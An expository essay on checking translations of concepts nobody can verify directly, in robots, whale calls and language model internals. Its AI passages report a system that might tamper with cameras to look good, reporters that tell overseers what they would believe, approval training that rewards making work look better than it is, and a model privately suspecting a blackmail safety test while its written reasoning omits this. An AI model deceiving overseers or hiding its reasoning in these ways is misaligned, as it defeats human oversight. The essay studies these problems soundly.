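The model also seems to grasp some rules. It was right 63% of the time and got all ten test grids right on 23% of the puzzles. If its errors had been random slips, it would have got all ten right on only about 1%. Having few examples also seems to be part of the problem. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 24 examples of each rule instead of three, the share of puzzles where it got all ten grids right rose from 2% to 58%.

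### Things that a network cannot tell apart

Another way to find a hidden difference is to check which things a machine treats as the same. The widow's robot treated the husband's coat and an old magazine as equivalent because nobody had touched either. Vision scientists use the word *metamers* for physically different things that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow.

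Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise images or speech. They started with a natural image x₀ and a picture x made of random noise. They then adjusted x to minimise

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the network's activity at a chosen layer when it receives x. By the end, the network responded to the two pictures in nearly the same way from that layer onwards, and gave them the same label.

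People had to sort these pictures into 16 categories, such as types of animal or vehicle. They could recognise pictures that matched the network's response at an early layer, but they did little better than guessing for the last layers, where many of the pictures looked like noise. The same thing happened with networks trained to recognise spoken words. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their pictures only to get a high score for some label, whereas these pictures also reproduced the network's internal response to a real photograph.

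Networks usually couldn't recognise each other's late-layer metamers either, so each network seems to ignore different things. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

People may have private metamers too. Nobody can measure a brain precisely enough to make a picture that reproduces its activity, so we can't run the same test on a person. Feather and colleagues replied that several changes to the networks had reduced the problem, so a system can recognise things without having such large peculiarities. Their pictures are also artificial, and a robot is unlikely to come across one in a home. The experiment shows that the networks' categories include things that people's don't, but it doesn't show how often this would cause a mistake there.

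Later work has had mixed success in closing the gap. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes pictures designed to match several networks at once. Pictures made with convolutional networks, an older design for vision, could be natural-looking and recognisable, but those made with transformers, the design behind most language models, were hard to recognise even when they looked natural. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points and the connections between them.

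### Reporting what people would believe

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer or could recognise the original picture. A robot with unfamiliar senses may detect things that its owner cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses a general version of this problem. In its example, a system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and chooses actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The system's predictions would account for the tampering, but people would see only a reassuring picture.

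One solution would be to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about what is really happening. Developers would train it on questions they can answer themselves, but two very different reporters would answer those questions correctly. A *direct translator* reports the information in the system's internal state, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe and reports that instead.

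Suppose the widow asks her robot whether anything is dangerously hot. In the last row of the table, a wire is overheating behind the plaster. The robot's heat camera detects that the wall is slightly warm, but she can't feel the warmth.

| Situation | What she would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle has just boiled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The kettle has been off all day | No | No | No |
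| A wire is overheating in the wall | No | Yes | No |

If developers train the reporter only on cases like the kettle, they are minimising

L = Σᵢ ℓ(R(zᵢ, qᵢ), hᵢ)

where zᵢ is the system's internal state, qᵢ is a question, R is the reporter, hᵢ is the answer that a person gave, and ℓ is a penalty for differing from it. Both reporters get a perfect score if the person's answers are all correct. More training doesn't help, because the only cases on which the reporters differ are ones that people would get wrong.

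If the training answers include human mistakes, the human simulator does better than the translator because it also predicts the mistakes. Even with all the mistakes removed, the answers would favour neither strategy, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Training might still favour the translator if it were simpler, but if the system represents the world very differently from people, translating its knowledge could be more complicated than predicting what people think. *ARC's first technical report*, which introduced the Alignment Research Center's work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

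Solving the easier cases would still be useful. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge* announced a talk in which Christiano planned to argue that it would go much of the way towards making powerful AI safe to use. He meant cases in which there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person. The hot wire is one of them, since the widow understands "hot" and only lacks a way to detect the heat. The robot's other concepts, such as how quickly a handprint fades, might be much harder to report.

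The general problem still appears to be unsolved. In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues showed mathematically that when people can observe only part of what an AI does, training it on their approval can reward it for making its work look better than it is. A May 2025 post listed in *eliciting latent knowledge*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, is about obstacles in the Alignment Research Center's later research programme on estimating very low probabilities.

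Researchers have made more progress on cases where they know what they are looking for. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. They then recovered the word from the model's internal activity. They could tell their method worked because they had chosen the word themselves.

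## How can a translation be checked when nobody knows both sides?

Cywiński and colleagues knew the right answer in advance, but nobody knows the right translation of a whale's calls, because nobody speaks both whale and English. The widow would have the same problem if her robot described one of its own concepts, because she couldn't compare the description with the concept. Animal communication is the clearest real case of this problem, and researchers have proposed ways to test a translation without knowing the right one.

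### Why a richer language may be easier to translate

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when a computer could learn to translate an animal's messages without any translated examples. It defines the correct translation as the one a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both languages would give. If whales discuss their sonar, even her best translation might be "(something about echolocation)".

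Their method relies on plausibility. A language model can estimate how likely a sentence is, and GPT-3 rated a calf nursing from its mother as over 1,000 times more likely than a calf nursing from its father. A translator that keeps producing unlikely sentences is probably wrong. The method therefore considers a large set of possible translators and picks the translator f that minimises

Σᵢ log [ 1 / ρ(f(xᵢ)) ]

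where the xᵢ are the recorded messages and ρ measures how plausible a translation is.

Anyone can do something similar with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose you know that sharks eat salmon and other sharks, and that salmon eat herring. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark". That makes "eog" salmon and "bennog" herring.

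Goldwasser and colleagues modelled each language as a network of this kind, with things as points and facts as the connections between them. They proved that, with at least 99% probability, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of things that English can name, r is the number that the animals can name, d is the average number of connections per thing, and m is the number of recorded messages. The common ground α runs from 0, if the two networks are unrelated, to 1, if they agree on every connection among the things both can name.

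Collecting more recordings reduces only the second term. The first falls when the two sides have more common ground or when the language is more complex, with more connections per thing. Halving α quadruples the first term, so the language would need four times as many connections per thing to offset this. Complexity helps because it makes wrong translations harder to sustain. If a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin", its translations will soon place turtles at the bottom of the ocean. It could translate "turtle" as something else, but then it would have to change everything the whales say about turtles too.

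In another model, the language has no structure at all, but some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then at most of the order of

ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators, |T| is the number of different messages in the language, and α is now the share of texts that are nonsense on both sides. Again, a richer language is easier to translate, provided that the translator itself is fairly simple.

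These results depend on strong assumptions. The correct translator must be among those considered, and it must never give two different messages the same translation. The measure of plausibility, learned from human writing, must not rule out things that whales say. In the network model, the meaning of a message must come from the meanings of its parts. The computer must also have unlimited time to search for the best translator.

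The guarantee is also loose. Suppose the animals' language has names for as many things as English does, half of all possible connections exist, and α is one half. The full version of the first bound guarantees nothing until the language has names for about 20,000 things. Goldwasser and colleagues' simulations of the network model used only ten things, and richer languages were indeed easier to translate, so the method may work far better than the proof guarantees. But nobody has shown that whales have a language of this kind.

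### The shuffle test

Even if people found the most plausible translator, they would have nothing to compare its English text with. A language model can invent a whole translation that reads well. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) illustrates this with translations of a passage in Santali, a language of India. One is about a sacred text, another about a railway line in Patna, and another about children who live among wild animals. Someone who doesn't know Santali can't tell which to trust.

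They proposed testing a translator in these steps:

1. Divide a recorded exchange into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Translate each turn separately, so that the translator can't use one turn to make the next one fit.
3. Shuffle the translated turns and ask a judge whether the original order or the shuffled one makes more sense.
4. Repeat this with other shuffles, and count how often the judge prefers the original.

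For an exchange of k turns with translations t₁ to tₖ, the score is

S = [1 / (k! − 1)] × Σ J(t₁…tₖ, shuffled version)

where J is 1 if the judge prefers the original order and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every other possible order. Six turns have 719 other orders, so the researchers used a random sample of ten. They showed each pair of versions twice, in opposite positions, because some language models tend to choose whichever text comes first.

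If a translator invents every turn without seeing the others, no order should make more sense than another, and the score should be about 0.5. In an imaginary example of a correct translation, a whale calf wants to dive, its mother objects that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the calf replies that it was fifty. The reply makes no sense before the objection, so the judge should usually pick the original order.

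But a perfect translator can also score 0.5. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that call "I'm here. Where are you?" over and over, with one "I'm hungry" in the middle. The hungry cow could have called first or last instead, so a judge can only guess. A score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence against a translation, even though a high score is evidence for one.

Simple signals make it easier to judge a program's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that work out which elements of a sequence are linked, as a grammarian links a verb to its subject. In a sequence of n elements, random guessing gets an average of 2/n of the links right. Primates' sequences are so short that guessing would get 51% right for geladas, a type of monkey, and over 79% for chimpanzees,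 compared with about 13% for human sentences. Any program that beats guessing must therefore be fairly accurate on chimpanzees, but mostly because a short sequence leaves few ways to be wrong. Counting only sequences of more than two elements lowers the figures to 41% for geladas and just over 56% for chimpanzees. A program could also link every element correctly without revealing what any of them means.

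### Trying the test on known languages

Paradise and colleagues couldn't compare their test with correct translations of whale calls, so they tried it on languages that do have translations. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little text online, and had 15 OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs of each article. GPT-5 judged the shuffles, and was suitable because it could recognise the original order of English paragraphs 96% of the time. GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English version of the article.

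They also had GPT-5 invent ten alien languages to widen the gap with English. In one, the speakers use neutrinos to talk through hundreds of kilometres of rock. The table shows how closely the shuffle scores correlated with the scores based on known translations.

| What the researchers compared | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of the languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

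For individual Wikipedia translations, the correlation was only 0.54. So the test seems good at ranking translators and languages, but much less reliable for judging whether a particular translation is right. Ranking these translators was fairly easy, since they ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

The invented languages are weaker evidence than they may seem. GPT-5 wrote the languages, judged the shuffles and was one of the translators. Every translator also received a long description of the language and its speakers, and nobody has such a description for whales.

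### Could a consistent mistake pass?

Paradise and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the test. It works only if people can divide the communication into turns that make sense to translate separately. It can miss faults that don't affect the order, such as text written in aLtErNaTiNg capitals. And if every turn happened to begin with a higher number than the one before, a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers correctly. They point out that anyone who read the translations would soon notice.

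A similar fault could be harder to spot. Suppose that whales call loudly at the start of an exchange and softly at the end. A translator that responded only to loudness could turn loud calls into greetings, soft ones into farewells, and everything between into small talk. The translation would read naturally and score well above 0.5.

A consistent mistranslation could pass too. If a translator always translated "dive" as "walk" and "surfaced" as "sat down", the calf would want to go for a walk, its mother would object that they sat down only ten breaths ago, and the calf would reply that it was fifty. The original order would still make the most sense, because replacing words consistently doesn't change how the turns fit together.

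Goldwasser and colleagues would expect this translator to be caught eventually, because it would keep producing absurd translations, such as whales meeting squid on a walk. This is a good answer if there are many recordings and the judge knows enough about whales to recognize the absurdity. It fails when two things have the same connections, as with left and right. It also helps less with a robot that has a concept based on how handprints fade, because hardly anyone has written about what is plausible for a handprint. Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the worst case, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

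### Other tests

The shuffle test uses only the translations. Other tests use more information, but each can still miss something.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translating back | Distinctions lost on the way | Errors that both directions share |
| Predicting new behaviour | Meanings that lead to wrong predictions | Different meanings that lead to the same prediction |
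| Playing back a signal, or changing an internal state | Signals that accompany behaviour without influencing it | Why the signal has its effect |
| Doing a task together | Misunderstandings that spoil the task | Differences that the task doesn't depend on |
| Asking the listener to restate | Wrong interpretations that the listener can put into words | Words that both sides use differently |

Translating back is probably the most tempting, because anyone can do it without knowing the other language. Let f translate from English and g translate back, so that g(f(x)) = x. Now let σ be any reversible mix-up of the other language's words, such as swapping its words for "hot" and "cold". If f makes this mistake and g makes it in reverse, the result is

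g(σ⁻¹(σ(f(x)))) = g(f(x)) = x

The English comes back perfectly, even though every message about temperature was wrong in the other language. The widow's robot could make a similarly undetected error by translating "doesn't matter" as "nobody handles it" and then translating that back as "doesn't matter". Using a separate translator to translate back would help, unless both had learned from the same faulty source.

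Predicting behaviour at least tests a translation against something outside the two languages. If a whale call means "let's dive", whales should dive after it. But if they dive to feed, they might also dive after a call that means "I'm hungry". To tell these meanings apart, researchers would have to find occasions when whales dive for some other reason.

Playing a recorded call to the animals gives better evidence that the call itself has an effect, but it can harm them. Paradise and colleagues cite studies in which sperm whales broke off dives when they heard killer whales, and song sparrows that kept hearing predators produced about 40% fewer young. Playback can also create the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Marmosets that heard friendly calls every day became friendlier to one another for a while.

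They argue that researchers could do without playback at first, because observation is so much cheaper. Suppose that recording one exchange costs 1/2,400 as much as one experiment, and that observers spend a quarter of the experimenters' budget. If each experiment reveals at most one bit of information about the best translator, then with many experiments the observers' translator should do worse by at most about

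√(6/2,400) = 0.05

on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof compares translators only by whichever score the researchers choose, however. If they choose the shuffle score, both translators could do equally well on it and share the same consistent mistake. Paradise and colleagues also accept that experiments may be especially useful for fine distinctions, for unfamiliar situations and for finding out what would happen if something were different. A consistent mistake is most likely to survive in just those places, as the robot's did until it came to the coat.

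Doing a task together can hide a difference for weeks, as the widow found out.

### Asking the listener what they understood

Asking the listener to restate a message is useless if they repeat the same words. The robot could have told the widow "I'll put away the things that don't matter" without understanding what she meant. Questions about the content are better because the listener has to use what they understood to answer them.

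Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) tested machine translation this way in *OUVIA*. English speakers recorded requests, for example to a pharmacist or a hotel, and one of four systems translated them into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered up to ten questions about each translated request, and someone who knew both languages marked the answers. The English speakers rated their satisfaction with each translation, their trust in it and their willingness to rely on it, both before and after seeing how the Portuguese speaker had done.

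The senders couldn't judge the Portuguese, but their first ratings averaged between 3.7 and 4.1 out of 5. After seeing the listeners' answers, American senders lowered their ratings by about 0.2 points, and senders whose first language was Hindi lowered theirs by about 0.4. In the end, the senders rated only about half of the 1,738 exchanges as usable. The listeners' share of correct answers predicted these final ratings better than standard measures of translation quality did, partly because the senders had just seen those answers. But the drop in ratings suggests that the answers revealed problems the senders hadn't noticed.

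Such questions mainly test whether the translation conveyed the facts. In *OUVIA*, they were about details such as names and quantities, and a listener can get all of those right and still think the speaker was being rude.

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tried to measure this wider kind of success. They had ten systems translate 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scene, a language model wrote a checklist, averaging 16 yes-or-no items, that covered the facts, the speaker's purpose and tone, and social conventions such as the level of politeness in Korean. All ten systems did best on facts, worse on purpose and tone, and worst on social conventions.

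In one scene, an Indonesian speaker tells someone that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version scored in the top quarter on a standard quality measure but met only two of the 23 checklist items, because it sounded cold where the speaker needed to sound warm. Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10% to 12% of the translations that standard measures put in the top quarter met no more than 60% of their checklist items. Standard measures also undervalued many good translations, since more than 60% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90% of their checklist items.

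Seven systems translated a set of difficult scenes better when they were given more context. They met 36% of the items when simply told to translate, 40% when they also had a description of the scene, 49% with detailed instructions about the purpose of the translation, and 51% with information about the two cultures.

These figures depend heavily on language models. Models played the recipients, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, marked them and was also one of the ten systems. Haznitrama and Oh did check its judgments against other models and human annotators. This was possible because some people know both Korean and Indonesian, but nobody could write a reliable checklist for what would sound warm to a whale.

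### Reading a machine from the inside

With a machine, researchers can try to translate its internal states directly, without relying on what it chooses to communicate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an internal state h, which is a long list of numbers, into a short text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training makes the average of

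‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible, where V writes the text and R rebuilds the state. The researchers report the share of the variation in the states that the rebuilt versions account for, from 0 for always guessing the average state to 1 for a perfect copy. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is translating back again, and it has the same weakness, because the two models can score full marks with any code they share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this goal doesn't require the text to be readable or related to what the state means. They kept it readable by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising V for moving too far from its starting point. In early trials without the summaries, some systems drifted into garbled text while getting better at rebuilding the states.

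*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a direct test of whether good rebuilding requires true descriptions. The experimenters trained two systems on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting one from Claude's normal summaries and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. In one false description, of an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

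| | Started from normal summaries | Started from false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims about the text judged accurate | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started from falsehoods rebuilt the states almost as well, although over 99% of its claims were wrong. This may be partly because both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word seems to matter a lot. A system trained only on the part of each summary about the end of the text reached 0.67. The false claims could also have been informative. If V always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, R can learn that fishing villages mean textiles, but a person reading the description would be misled.

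The experiment used one small model and little training data, and Anthropic's system for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Its claims about a text's theme were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details. But its rebuilding score was lower than either small system's (it accounted for only 61% of the variation), so a higher score doesn't mean a more truthful description.

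Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by changing the descriptions before R saw them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the rebuilding only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. The test wouldn't catch a false claim like the fishing villages, though, because a paraphrase would repeat it.

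Their interventions are better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, used R to turn both versions into states, and added the difference between the two to the model's own state. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edited description. The descriptions also led to a correct prediction about something the researchers hadn't known. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the model used it. The researchers suspected that the model's training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples.

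So some of these descriptions capture something the model uses. But even an intervention that works may not show that a description's ordinary meaning matches what the state records. Suppose a system like this described the coat robot's state as "an unimportant object", and R rebuilt the state perfectly. The widow would think the robot had judged the object's importance, when the state recorded that nobody had touched it. If an engineer edited the description to "an important object", the robot might well leave the coat on its hook, because R would turn those words into the state for things people handle. To detect the mismatch, someone would have to test an object that was important but untouched.

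### What a machine is ready to say

Pierucci and colleagues describe another approach, the Jacobian Lens by Gurnee and colleagues, which finds patterns of activity inside a model that make particular words more likely later in its output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that a model can put into words its *J-space*. They compare it to a global workspace, which in one theory of the mind makes certain information available to many processes at once, including speech.

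J-space is only one part of a model's activity. If a robot's concept of a fading handprint affected its movements but not its speech, this method would presumably miss it. It would presumably also miss most of the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues hope to find. The method also links a state to the words that state leads to, and those words might not mean the same thing to the model as they do to us. For example, a state that made the coat robot say "unimportant" would still be about touching.

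People can also read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. This is the easiest translation to use because it is already in English. But it may leave out things that affected the answer, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become a less reliable record.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found examples of such omissions. One safety test checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the description of its internal state included the thought that this felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

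The researchers looked for signs of this suspicion in 16 sets of tests. In ten of them, the suspicion appeared in the descriptions for more than 5% of the model's responses, and in seven of those ten, it never appeared in the model's written output. By comparison, it appeared in the descriptions for 4% of ordinary coding sessions. But across all the blackmail tests, it appeared more often in the written output than in the descriptions, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response.

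Comparing the two records can therefore reveal things that either alone would miss. Agreement between them is less reassuring, because the model that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the model it describes. Both models may use a word in the same way, but not in the way the reader understands it.
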